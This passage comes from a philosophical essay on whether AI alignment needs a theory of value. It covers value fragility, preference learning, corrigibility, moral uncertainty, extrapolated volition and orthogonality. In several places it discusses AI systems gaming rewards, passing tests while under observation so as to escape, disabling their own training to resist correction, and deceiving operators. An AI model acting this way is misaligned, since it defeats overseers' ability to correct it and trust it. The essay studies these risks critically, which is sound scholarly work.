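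Yudkowsky argues that most possible maximisers would explore only for as long as it was efficient, and would then repeat the best thing they had found. So a successful mind need not get bored, even though exploring new possibilities is useful. People want novelty for its own sake because of the particular way they evolved.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a more general reason in a 2014 comment. If an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) applies this to a proposal to have a machine produce as many signs of human happiness as possible. The machine would do best by building vast numbers of mechanical figures that imitate happy people, because the goal doesn't require anyone to be happy. If the designers then forbid the figures, the machine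 will switch to the next-best option they forgot to forbid, such as stimulating the pleasure centres of people's brains.

The harm from leaving something out of a controller's goal depends on how the omitted thing combines with the rest. Suppose a controller divides ten units of flood protection between a town, which gets *x*, and a farm, which gets *y*. If its goal includes only the town, it sets *x* = 10 and *y* = 0. If the true value of the result is *x* × *y*, perhaps because the town cannot live without the farm's food, this division is worth 0, while an even split would be worth 25. If the true value is *x* + *y*, every division is worth 10, so the omission does no harm. Even when the two values multiply, the result is worth 24 if the controller stops at six units for the town and leaves the rest for the farm.

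Yudkowsky's examples resemble the case in which values multiply, and they also assume a machine that maximises without limit over the whole future. Whether human values combine by multiplying is a question for axiology, so the fragility premise already relies on part of a theory of value. Some omissions are surely less serious. Russell says in *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*, that machines could resolve most moral dilemmas wrongly without catastrophe for humanity.

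### What training rewards

The figure of 9/10 in the shutdown example comes from drawing goals at random, but no company makes a machine that way. Training is supposed to make some goals much more likely than others. If it reliably produced machines that rank shutdown on request above everything else, it would not matter that most imaginable goals favour staying on. Tarsney accepts that convergence shows danger only if we also assume that developers cannot be confident, before deploying an agent, that training has removed the tendency. He is not sure whether this will be a hard problem.

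Training seems to leave open much of what an AI will value. To predict text well, a language model must be able to continue a swindler's letter as well as a doctor's. Human approval is a better guide to good conduct, but people also approve of flattery and of mistakes they don't notice. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes in view. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. The designers had chosen a bad measure, but training can also go wrong when the reward is sound. Another program learned in training to collect keys and use them to open chests. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

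Soares doubts that careful testing would expose every such mistake. He retells a parable about a program trained to recognise photographs of tanks hidden in woods. It did extremely well on pictures its makers had held back for testing, then failed on new ones. They had photographed the tanks on a cloudy day and the empty woods on a sunny one, and the program had learned to tell dark pictures from bright ones. If designers leave something important out of the training examples, they are likely to leave it out of the tests as well. A system that could detect that it was being observed might also pass every test, because passing would be its only way to get out and pursue its actual goal.

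Thorstad replies that all this matters only if the resulting goals are badly wrong. A machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. He also thinks the telling examples involve very simple systems. A language model, by contrast, can explain why hoarding keys would be silly. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the obvious moral reasons.

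Soares had already answered part of this by pointing out that people understand that sex evolved for reproduction and use contraception anyway. A machine could likewise understand what its makers intended and pursue something else. But GPT-4o also declined the plan, which is modest evidence that training on approval can produce decent aims as well as knowledge of what people consider decent. The evidence is only modest because the model was describing what it would do in an imaginary case, with nothing at stake.

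Premise 3 holds if "single out" means that training rules out every bad goal, because goals that lead to the same behaviour in training can lead to different behaviour elsewhere. This does not imply that training usually leads to bad goals, or to goals bad enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Russell's change of aim

In the 2014 comment, Russell said AI researchers should change their field's goal from pure intelligence to "intelligence that is provably aligned with human values". He regarded this as part of the ordinary work of AI, just as containment is part of nuclear fusion research. The usual view, which Russell calls the standard model, is that a machine is better the more effectively it achieves whatever objective it is given. He thinks this works only if the objective is complete and correct or people can easily reset the machine. His alternative, in words Cannon quotes from the 2019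 book, is "machines whose actions can be expected to achieve our objectives".

Russell is probably the best-known scientist to put value at the centre of AI design, yet he does not want anyone to write a theory of value into a machine. Gardels quotes him as saying that "putting in values" is exactly the mistake to avoid, because they are so hard to get right. In his book, he sets out three principles instead. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them ultimately from human behaviour. By preferences he means everything from pizza to the survival of humanity, and he wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer.

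Gardels objected that people around the world share no single idea of the good life. Russell replied that a machine that maximised the sum of everyone's utilities would respect such differences, because it would follow a group's preferences when an action affected only that group. When groups conflict, somebody has to make trade-offs, whether that is a machine, the United Nations or a company. But maximising the sum of everyone's utilities is a form of utilitarianism, which many philosophers reject. Russell also says that a person's right to life outweighs someone else's religious conviction that they should die. Nearly everyone would agree, but this too is a judgement about value, and it does not follow from the two people's preferences alone. So Russell can leave questions of value to individuals only when their preferences do not conflict.

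### Machines that obey or accept correction

Engineers might avoid most of these questions by building a machine that follows instructions, or at least one that lets people correct it. They would not need to know everything that matters about the river, because they could stop the controller and change its program if it did something foolish.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) separates the problem of specifying the right objective from that of keeping a system safe when its objective is not quite what the designer intended. A series of posts on LessWrong similarly starts from how hard it would be to give an AI the correct utility function, and reexamines the arguments for using utility functions at all. Bruiger would prefer software tools for particular tasks, with a deliberately limited capacity to improve themselves.

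Soares discusses a "do what I mean" design, in which the machine models its operator, infers what the operator wants and acts on it. He thinks this might be enough for a concrete task, such as curing cancer and then waiting for instructions. It might not be enough when the operators themselves don't know what they want, or want whatever they would choose if they had more knowledge and more time to think.

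A machine may also have reason to resist correction. Soares imagines one that gives a high rating to a world full of happy mechanical figures. It predicts that further training will lower that rating, and that it will then make fewer figures. That outcome is worse by its present ratings, so it has reason to disable the part of itself that learns from training, just as the floodgate controller has reason to block the engineers' change. Soares calls a machine corrigible if its goals give it no reason to resist correction or shutdown, or to deceive or manipulate its operators. In 2015 he knew of no complete proposal for building one. Developers now routinely retrain and shut down their models, but that doesn't show whether a much more capable system would allow this.

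Suppose engineers solve this problem and the floodgate controller obeys instructions perfectly. The council has told it to protect the town. One night the river is rising, and the farmer rings to say that people are sleeping in the barn, which the council never mentioned. Somebody must decide whose instructions count, including whether the controller should take orders from the farmer or from a caller who has the mayor's password. Somebody must also decide what unclear instructions mean, including whether "protect the town" covers people who are only visiting the farm. Soares asks the same question on a larger scale. A very capable and obedient machine could put the future of humanity in the hands of a tiny group, and he thinks it should serve everyone's interests instead. That requires deciding how to weigh conflicting preferences and whether children, animals and people not yet born count.

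This reply shows that obedient machines don't remove the need for judgements about value, but not that their designers need a theory of value. Hospitals and armies have rules about who may give orders and which orders to refuse, and they drew them up without first agreeing on what is good for its own sake. A town could likewise vote on who commands its floodgate and tell the controller to ask when an instruction is unclear. These arrangements work because the people who follow them share a lot of common sense. They will work less well when a machine must act faster than anyone can answer its questions, or when it faces choices that no human institution has had to make.

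### A missing theory or a missing method

Lacking a theory of value is different from lacking a method of instilling values. A town lacks the theory if its engineers can install any goal they like in the controller, but nobody knows what the farm is worth. It lacks the method if its philosophers have worked out exactly how much the farm matters, but the engineers can't get the controller to use that answer reliably.

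Most of the cases that make the argument persuasive are like the first town. No serious theory of value implies that it is good to give everyone tumours or to fill the world with mechanical figures that imitate joy. The designers in these stories would know at once that something had gone wrong, but they cannot put what they know into a form that reliably guides the machine. Soares thinks that a machine might fail to keep to its goal even if that goal were simply to produce diamond, which involves hardly any moral philosophy. Premises 1 to 3 therefore support the conclusion that AI lacks a method more directly than the conclusion that it lacks a theory, which is the complaint in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*.

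The strongest argument for needing a theory of value is that value may be fragile. If a single omission could ruin everything, designers would want to check that they had left nothing out, and they can't do that without an idea of what belongs on the list. A machine that learned from people might fill some of the gaps, but it would still need to know what counts as evidence that people value something. A perfect method for making machines do exactly what their designers specify would make the question in the second town more urgent, because the machines would also carry out the designers' mistakes.

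## What a theory of value would have to supply

The complaint that alignment research has no theory of value is based on a review of 94 papers, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. Six researchers started from four much-cited papers, mostly about training models on human preferences, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They kept the 94 that did more than mention value alignment in passing. Two annotators answered the same questions about each paper and found that 79 per cent neither define nor describe what they mean by values, 82 per cent use preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87 per cent use some form of utility maximisation.

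The figure of 79 per cent is rather uncertain, because the annotators often disagreed with one another. The paper gives their average agreement as about 85 per cent, but the rates it lists for individual questions average about 70. They agreed 84 per cent of the time on whether a paper uses utility maximisation, but only 75 per cent of the time on whether it defines value, and 51 per cent on whether it treats values as fixed or changing. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement about definitions was 0.22.

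The choice of papers also favours the result, because following citations from famous work on learning from preferences mostly leads to more work on learning from preferences. The annotators say that the 87 per cent is unsurprising, since RLHF works by maximising a score. The count is good evidence that a large and influential body of engineering work uses preferences without asking what values are, but poor evidence about people who work on alignment in other ways. It also doesn't show that the missing definitions do any harm. People made useful thermometers long before physicists understood heat, but they could check them against melting ice, and it is less obvious what anyone could check a measure of value against.

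### Someone who wishes she would stop scrolling

A nurse who has to be up at six is watching short videos on her phone at one in the morning. She wants to watch the next video but wishes she didn't. An AI assistant on her phone could lock the app, remind her of the time or leave her alone.

If what is good for the nurse is getting what she prefers, the assistant has to know which preference to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that preferences come in layers and that it is unclear which layer should have authority. Her wish about her own wants may be more considered than the wants themselves, but that doesn't settle whether it should win. Suppose a man brought up to think novels sinful loves reading them and wishes he didn't. Most people would side with his love of novels. Something other than the layer at which each preference sits must distinguish his case from the nurse's.

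Economists and philosophers have tried to repair the preference view by counting only the preferences a person would have with full information, or by excluding choices made under conditions such as addiction. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) reply in *Full-Stack Alignment* that somebody still has to decide what counts as full information and which conditions to exclude. Preferences alone cannot settle this, so the repairs rely on judgements from outside the theory about what is good for people. They add that even collecting preferences requires some theory of value, because one could ask about endlessly many comparisons. To find out whether the nurse values integrity, an interviewer has to know that questions about keeping a promise under pressure would reveal it.

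Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that preferences are not basic. People construct them from reasons, and a record that someone chose A over B leaves the reasons out. If the nurse is scrolling at one in the morning to see what her sister has posted, she would welcome a message from her sister, but if she is scrolling because she can't sleep, she might not. The record of what she watched is the same in both cases. Preferences can also adapt to addictive surroundings, so a feed could satisfy her preferences by first teaching her to want its videos.

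Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead judge an AI system by the standards that suit its role, such as being a good assistant. They think developers partly do this already. RLHF raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful or truthful, which means applying a standard rather than reporting what they would enjoy. If that is right, the finding that preferences stand in for values in 82 per cent of papers may be a better description of how researchers talk about their methods than of what AI systems learn from them. But "a good assistant" is itself an evaluative term, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a good assistant would lock the phone.

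Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain bad, have a more definite answer. They would add up the enjoyment of another hour of videos, subtract tomorrow's exhaustion, and lock the app if the total was negative, as it probably is. But if the nurse's shift started at noon and the company made its videos a little more pleasant, hedonists would have the assistant keep showing them, even if she still wished she had spent the evening learning the guitar.

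Pluralists think that several things are good in themselves and that none of them reduces to the others. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, include health, life satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships in human flourishing. A list like this explains how losing sleep while keeping up with friends can be bad for the nurse's health but good for her relationships. An assistant guided by such a list could also become paternalistic and try to improve her life against her will. Laukkonen and colleagues would therefore let users authorise a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher-order goals. If the nurse had set the app at nine in the evening to lock at eleven, the assistant would be following her instructions by locking it. But if she orders it to unlock the app at one in the morning, someone has to decide which of her instructions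 counts.

Edelman and colleagues favor "thick" concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. Calling people honest, for example, both praises them and describes how they talk. A thick model of value restricts what may count as a value and records the reasons behind it. In one such method, a language model interviews people about a difficult question, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Many people would answer with a slogan like "pro-life" or "pro-choice", so the interviewer asks what they would consider in choosing a reply, such as whether it is kind or supportive. If the nurse were asked the same question about an evening with friends, she might say she notices whether people are frank about how they are. A system that had recorded her answer could distinguish friendship from hours spent on an app.

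Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many social norms are oppressive, which makes social practice an unreliable guide to value. Edelman and colleagues therefore want a test for when one value improves on another. The better value might correct an error or omission in the other, or explain when each of two conflicting values should give way. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as ways of respecting the other person. Such a test would assess how well people reason about values, which brings the theory of value closer to the theory of knowledge.

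### Hard choices

A machine with the right list of goods may still find that no option is best. Suppose the nurse is thinking of leaving the hospital to teach biology. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that two such options can be "on a par". In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) explain that things on a par are comparable in importance, but neither is better and they aren't equal. An extra £100 a year for nursing plainly wouldn't settle the nurse's choice, though it would if the two jobs were exactly equal.

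No single utility function can represent someone who thinks neither nursing nor teaching is the better job, and still thinks so after nursing improves slightly. If both jobs score 50, any improvement to nursing makes it better, and if the scores differ, one job was already better. Giving each job two scores works better. For example, nursing might score 8 for usefulness and 3 for free time, while teaching scores 3 and 8. One job counts as better only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one. Nursing with a usefulness of 8.1 is then better than nursing with 8, but neither version is better or worse than teaching. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend exploring representations like this. They accept that a machine using one will sometimes have no recommendation, and think a good assistant should then help the person make an informed choice and stay neutral about the answer.

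The example doesn't prove that parity exists. An extra £100 also wouldn't settle the matter if one job were better and the nurse couldn't tell which, so she can't conclude from her indecision that there is no best job.

Designers who have to choose can at least show what their choice depends on. *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026) proposes ruling out any option that violates minimum requirements of dignity, justice, autonomy or privacy, then weighting the remaining considerations and varying the weights to see when the ranking changes. In its healthcare example, this shows how much weight accuracy needs before it outweighs privacy or fairness in choosing a diagnostic system, but not which weights are right.

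### Whose values, and who decides

Some philosophers think designers shouldn't start by searching for the right theory of value. Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that they should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, instead of trying to identify the true ones. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats alignment as a governance question about whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. For example, the nurse's video feed may be very well aligned with the company that earns money from each extra minute she watches, even if it serves her poorly.

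Researchers often seem to pass over this question, since 91 per cent of the annotated papers did not name a particular group whose values a system should follow. The annotators quote one exception, the paper that applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3, which acknowledged aligning the model to "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

LaCroix argues that a theory of value cannot rely on "the values of humanity", because the set of specific values that everyone shares shrinks to almost nothing as the group grows. If there are ten candidate values and each person independently accepts each one with a probability of 0.9, two people will share about eight of them on average. Fifty people will share 10 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.05, so they will usually share none. This exaggerates the effect, because real people's values are not independent and almost everyone dislikes pain. But LaCroix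 is right that the values most likely to be shared by everyone, such as justice and welfare, are too abstract to determine what a machine should do.

A designer could add up people's preferences without requiring them to agree. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that writers on AI often use to support this. Suppose that each person and the machine satisfy the usual consistency conditions, that they share the same beliefs, and that the machine prefers one thing to another whenever everybody does. Then its utility function must have the form

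U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

where each person's utility function has a fixed weight. The theorem does not determine the weights. Because a utility scale has no natural unit, doubling the numbers for one person has the same effect as doubling that person's weight. So people's preferences alone do not tell the designer what it would be to count everyone equally.

The result also depends on what the designer asks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users, when asked, say they would enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted stories. That doesn't settle whether the model should do it, and one might give copyright holders a veto. Any such rule needs a defence, which will appeal to something like fairness or respect. Choosing who decides also leaves questions of value open. A panel that sets limits on video feeds still has to judge whether lost sleep matters more than the freedom to waste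 an evening, and its members will want reasons for their votes.

### What people would want if they knew more

Designers who distrust their own answers about what is valuable might leave the question to the machine. Bostrom calls this indirect normativity, and *Superintelligence 14*, a forum discussion of his book, summarises it as specifying a way to specify what we value. The best-known version is older and comes from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

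Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on the volition of humankind as a whole. It would work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agreed. A strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might prevail over a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent, so agreement here is not a majority vote.

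Yudkowsky suggested three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much a person contradicts herself, as the nurse would if she complained both when the assistant locked the app and when it didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. The distance is short for the nurse, because she would probably agree at once that she would rather be asleep. As these three grow, the machine should do less to steer people towards anything, though it may still stop them from doing something they would regret. If the result becomes too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

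Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* turns the proposal into an account of what "right" means. On this account, what is right is whatever a person's present way of deciding would lead to if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. People can therefore be mistaken about what is right and can learn more about it. A pill that made someone approve of murder would not make murder right, just as a pill that made someone miscount apples would not change how many there were.

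But some of these improvements involve judgements of value. The page says the extrapolation must exclude arguments that merely hack a person's brain, so someone has to separate good persuasion from bad. It also includes greater self-control, which it says raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. That was the question in dispute about the nurse. If the designers define the improved nurse as one whose wish for sleep governs her wish for videos, the extrapolation only reproduces their own judgement about which wish should govern.

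Learning can also replace a goal instead of revealing a better way to reach it. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle about patterns on a grid. Education might turn the hunter-gatherer into the computer scientist, and a different education might produce someone who cared about neither the tribe nor the puzzle. Yudkowsky would count this as spread. If most of what people care about has a lot of spread, the machine will have little to act on.

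### Weighing moral theories

A machine could also act under moral uncertainty, giving each of several moral theories a probability and choosing the option with the highest average value. This is the expected-utility formula with moral theories in place of states of the world:

EV(a) = Σ P(T) · V(a,T)

Here P(*T*) is the probability that theory *T* is correct, and V(*a*,*T*) is how good act *a* is if *T* is correct. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.6 to a theory on which only the nurse's welfare matters and 0.4 to one on which only her freedom to choose matters.

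| Option | Value on the welfare theory | Value on the freedom theory | Average | Average with the freedom scale halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the app | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave her alone | 0 | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Remind her of the time | 7 | 16 | 10.6 | 7.4 |

If the assistant can only lock the app or leave her alone, it leaves her alone, by 8 to 6. But nothing in the freedom theory explains why its scale should run to 20. If it ran to 10, the options would stay in the same order and the gaps between them in the same proportion, but the assistant would lock the app, by 6 to 4, with the 0.6 and 0.4 unchanged. Justifying one scale over the other requires knowing how much a loss of freedom on one theory matters compared with a loss of welfare on the other, and neither theory contains that comparison.

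One remedy is to rescale every theory's values to run from 0 to 1. This gives each theory the same amount at stake, even if one implies that locking a phone is trivial and the other that it is a serious wrong. It also makes the answer depend on options nobody would choose. If the assistant could also confiscate the phone for a month, and this had a value of −80 on the freedom theory, that theory's scale would cover 100 points instead of 20. The advantage it assigns to leaving the nurse alone over locking the app would then count for a fifth as much.

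The machine could avoid comparing scales by following whichever theory is most probable. It would then lock the app if it had 51 per cent confidence in a theory on which this did a little good and 49 per cent in one on which it was a grave wrong. Absolute prohibitions are even harder to include, because any finite penalty understates them and an infinite one would make a theory with a tiny probability determine the choice in every case.

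In practice, the problem of scales may matter less than these examples suggest. In the table, reminding the nurse has the highest average under both scales, and would still have it if the freedom scale ran to anything between about 6 and 52. A machine can sometimes act sensibly without a precise exchange rate by looking for options that score fairly well under several theories, but it can't do this when the only options are extreme.

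### From a question of value to a question of knowledge

Under either indirect method, designers have to build a machine that can predict what people would conclude after better reasoning, or that can assign sensible probabilities to moral theories, instead of deciding for themselves whether sleep matters more than freedom. If the machine does this badly, it may act terribly even though nobody gave it a bad goal. This largely turns a question about value into one about knowledge, which a defender of the knowledge-first view could fairly count as a gain. Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference goes further. As a reference page on the EA Forum describes it, the principle holds that people should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than theirs. That would seem to include any beliefs it has about what is good.

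As in value learning, the designers still make some value judgements. They choose whose volition to extrapolate, what counts as better reasoning and how to compare moral theories. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to follow people's own standards, "as we wish that extrapolated". But the machine needs a procedure for identifying those standards, and the designers have to write the first one.

There may also be nothing for the machine to learn. Dobbe and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about norms, which an agent could reduce by learning, from cases in which people have not yet settled on any standard. For the latter, they call for deliberation among the people affected. If nursing and teaching are on a par, a machine that treats the choice as a gap in its knowledge will keep looking for an answer that doesn't exist, or will invent one. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this by saying that the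 AI should leave options open where humanity has not yet decided. But to follow that advice, the AI has to tell an undecided question from a difficult one, and the nurse's hesitation looks the same in both cases.

Moral beliefs are also harder to test than most others. Forecasters learn within days whether a flood forecast was wrong, and Solomonoff's proof that his learner's total error is finite assumes that the learner sees each new bit of data. No comparable observation shows that 0.4 was the wrong probability for the freedom theory. Deutsch would answer that criticism can correct moral ideas as it corrects scientific ones, and people do sometimes abandon a moral view because of an argument. But a machine can learn from criticism in this way only if it can recognise a good moral argument, and people disagree more about which moral arguments are good than about whether a river flooded.

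Small extrapolations from what a person wants now are the easiest to check. The assistant can lock the app tonight and ask the nurse at breakfast whether she is glad it did. Her answer would be evidence, though not proof, of whether it had understood what she wanted. An extrapolation to what she would want after a century of learning and reflection can't be checked this way, because nobody can ask the person she would become.

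## Whether knowing what is good leads to pursuing it

Suppose the floodgate controller has correctly concluded that it would be wrong to drown the people asleep in the farmer's barn. It might still open the gate. Anyone who thinks that more knowledge does not repair bad goals has to believe this is possible, but those who disagree may think that a mind that really grasped why drowning them was wrong would keep the gate shut.

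In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. For example, "people are sleeping in the barn" and "opening the gate would drown them" are both statements of fact. These facts don't imply that the controller ought to keep the gate shut, and neither would any further facts from a better survey of the river. That conclusion also requires the premise that the controller ought not to drown people, which already contains an "ought".

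Engineers run into the gap between knowledge and good behavior when they have machines learn from what people do. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* describes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned conversation from Twitter users and began imitating their racist remarks. It also describes a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. The wheelchair behaved well because those pedestrians did, and a crowded New York street might have produced a "demon wheelchair". Both machines learned correctly how the people around them behaved, but the ethical judgment came from whoever chose which people they would learn from.

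A player can understand perfectly how the pieces in a game move and still not know which result to seek. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* borrows Russell's example of chess and suicide chess, which have nearly the same rules but opposite goals.

### Two claims that would connect knowledge to conduct

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks. If it is correct, a machine might discover that drowning people is wrong, though it could not deduce this from facts about river levels. But Hume also held that a belief cannot move anyone to act without some desire, so the machine might make the discovery and have no motivation to act on it. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines motivational internalism as the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings at least some motivation to act on it,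 which would rule this out. Externalists think a person can make such a judgement and be entirely unmoved.

| | Internalism is true | Internalism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism is true | A machine that learns the moral truth has a motive to follow it | A machine can learn the moral truth and not care |
| Moral realism is false | A machine has a motive to follow its moral judgements, but no independent truth makes them right | There is no independent truth to learn, and moral judgements may not move the machine |

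Moral knowledge is enough for good conduct only in the upper-left combination, and only under two further conditions. The machine must be able to find the moral truth, and its motive to follow that truth must be stronger than its other motives. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the full set of conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It includes realism, the ability of any sufficiently intelligent agent to learn the moral truth, and a form of internalism strong enough to make the agent act on it.

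Philosophers are divided on both claims. In the 2020 survey reported in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62.1 per cent of those who answered accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26.1 per cent towards anti-realism. On moral motivation, 41.0 per cent favoured internalism and 39.3 per cent externalism. If the answers were independent, about a quarter of philosophers would accept both realism and internalism. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real share is probably lower. One reason may be that some internalists explain moral motivation by treating moral judgements as attitudes rather than beliefs about moral facts.

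Opinion may also be moving away from internalism. PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* shows that, in departments comparable across its two surveys, support for internalism fell from 34.9 per cent in 2009 to 29.6 per cent in 2020, while support for externalism rose from 29.8 to 33.2 per cent. None of this shows who is right, but it would be rash to build a powerful machine on the assumption that both claims are true.

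### Whether a machine would question its goal

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the usual argument for catastrophe relies on two senses of "intelligence". Instrumental intelligence is skill at reaching a given goal. General intelligence covers the full range of human abilities, including asking whether a goal is worth having. They consider the orthogonality thesis plausible for instrumental intelligence, but argue that a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control.

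A program that only searches for chess moves has no information about electricity. To become dangerous in the way Omohundro describes, it has to reason about things outside the game and realise that it can't win if someone turns it off. But people who can reason about things outside the game notice other things too. An adult playing a small child, for example, may decide that the point is for both of them to have fun, and lose on purpose. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that can think about its power supply couldn't also think about whether winning matters.

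Häggström accepts that a machine could think about whether its goal is good, but asks what standard it would use. Suppose a machine built to make paperclips wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. If its only measure of "better" is the number of paperclips, it will keep its goal for the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot. It could also work out that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments, and reply that it cares about paperclips, not commandments.

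He allows for strange exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The paperclip machine would then rewrite its goal for the sake of paperclips.

In this reply, Häggström assumes that the machine has a fixed final goal from which all its standards come. He admits that this makes his argument somewhat circular, because if the Tall Order is true, a superintelligence could not keep such a goal. He is right by definition about a machine that maximises a fixed utility function, but less clearly right about a language model, which has no separate utility function that an engineer could point to. Müller and Cannon need some reason to think that reflection would motivate the machine as well as inform it. They acknowledge that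 a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation, but think that anyone who relies on this possibility has to argue for it.

The truth could lie between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, with the idea of treating a machine's changing goal as a path that may eventually settle at some point. If the orthogonality thesis is right, nearly every goal is a possible stopping point, and if the Tall Order is right, there is only one, but there might instead be a few dozen. In that case, designers could not give a superintelligence whatever lasting goal they liked, but they could try to start it near a good one.

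### Goals that a machine has to learn

Without assuming internalism, Petersen (2016) tries to show in *Superintelligence as superethical* that a machine could reason its way to ethics. He begins by noting that even a trivial goal is hard to specify. Telling a machine to maximise paperclips leaves open whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether something is still a paperclip when nobody has any paper left to clip. Nobody could write down every answer in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

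A machine that learns its goals seems to need a standard of success. If it corrects its goal by some deeper standard, that standard was its real goal all along, and if it has no deeper standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma" and thinks coherence offers a way out. The machine can adjust its beliefs and possible goals until they fit together. He thinks coherence is definite enough to guide this reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. He compares the process to people working out what they really want. We think Scrooge has improved, and not just changed, when he comes to prefer good cheer to money.

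Coherence also has to extend over time. Bostrom thought that Parfit's man who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays could plan brilliantly. Petersen uses the philosopher Sharon Street's version, in which a woman called Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save on the anaesthetic. She knows that she will be horrified and cancel when the day comes, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that someone who has to work against her future self is not planning well.

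He then argues that coherence leads to concern for others. A program that can copy and rewrite itself has no sharp boundary between its future self and a descendant that carries on its projects. It directs these successors towards its own goals, and it can see that its human designers directed it in the same way. Petersen therefore expects it to treat its designers' intentions as part of its own goal, and they presumably wanted paperclips that people could use. The designers' goals are continuous with other people's, so the program would look for a coherent way to fit everyone's goals together. Petersen thinks this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

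Petersen's argument is weakest in its step from knowing what one's makers wanted to wanting it too. A woman may understand why her parents hoped she would become a doctor and have no wish to be one. A machine that is still learning its goal might give more weight to its makers' hopes, but only if its designers have built it to treat those hopes as relevant when it learns. Petersen also accepts that his argument doesn't cover a machine with a simple, exactly specified goal, such as making clips of a certain alloy, shape and size. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

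### What internalism would guarantee

Internalism may offer less protection than the table suggests. Dung considers amoralists, such as a professor who writes excellent papers on why cruelty is wrong but feels no reluctance to be cruel. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, only that the professor sincerely judges cruelty to be wrong, because they think a sincere judgement comes with a motive. A superintelligence could likewise say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. An internalist would say that it had not made a genuine moral judgement, but Dung remarks that this "is not comforting".

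Internalists can treat moral knowledge as sufficient for motivation partly because they are strict about what counts as a moral judgement. An intelligent machine might predict every verdict of an ideal moral judge without making any of those judgements itself. Many internalists also hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might not meet that condition.

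Intelligence and morality could instead be connected through how minds develop. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, cites evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral features of a situation may depend on each other. If so, engineers could not easily remove a machine's moral responsiveness without making it less intelligent. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values.

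Dung answers that reinforcement learning can train a system to excel at almost any score, even a pointless one. Some video game programs have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game. He leaves open whether this would also be true of a system that could handle a wide range of real-world tasks. Railton's suggestion therefore deserves testing, but even if intelligence is linked to sensitivity to moral features, intelligent machines might not care enough about those features to act well.

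### Moral truth that does not favour people

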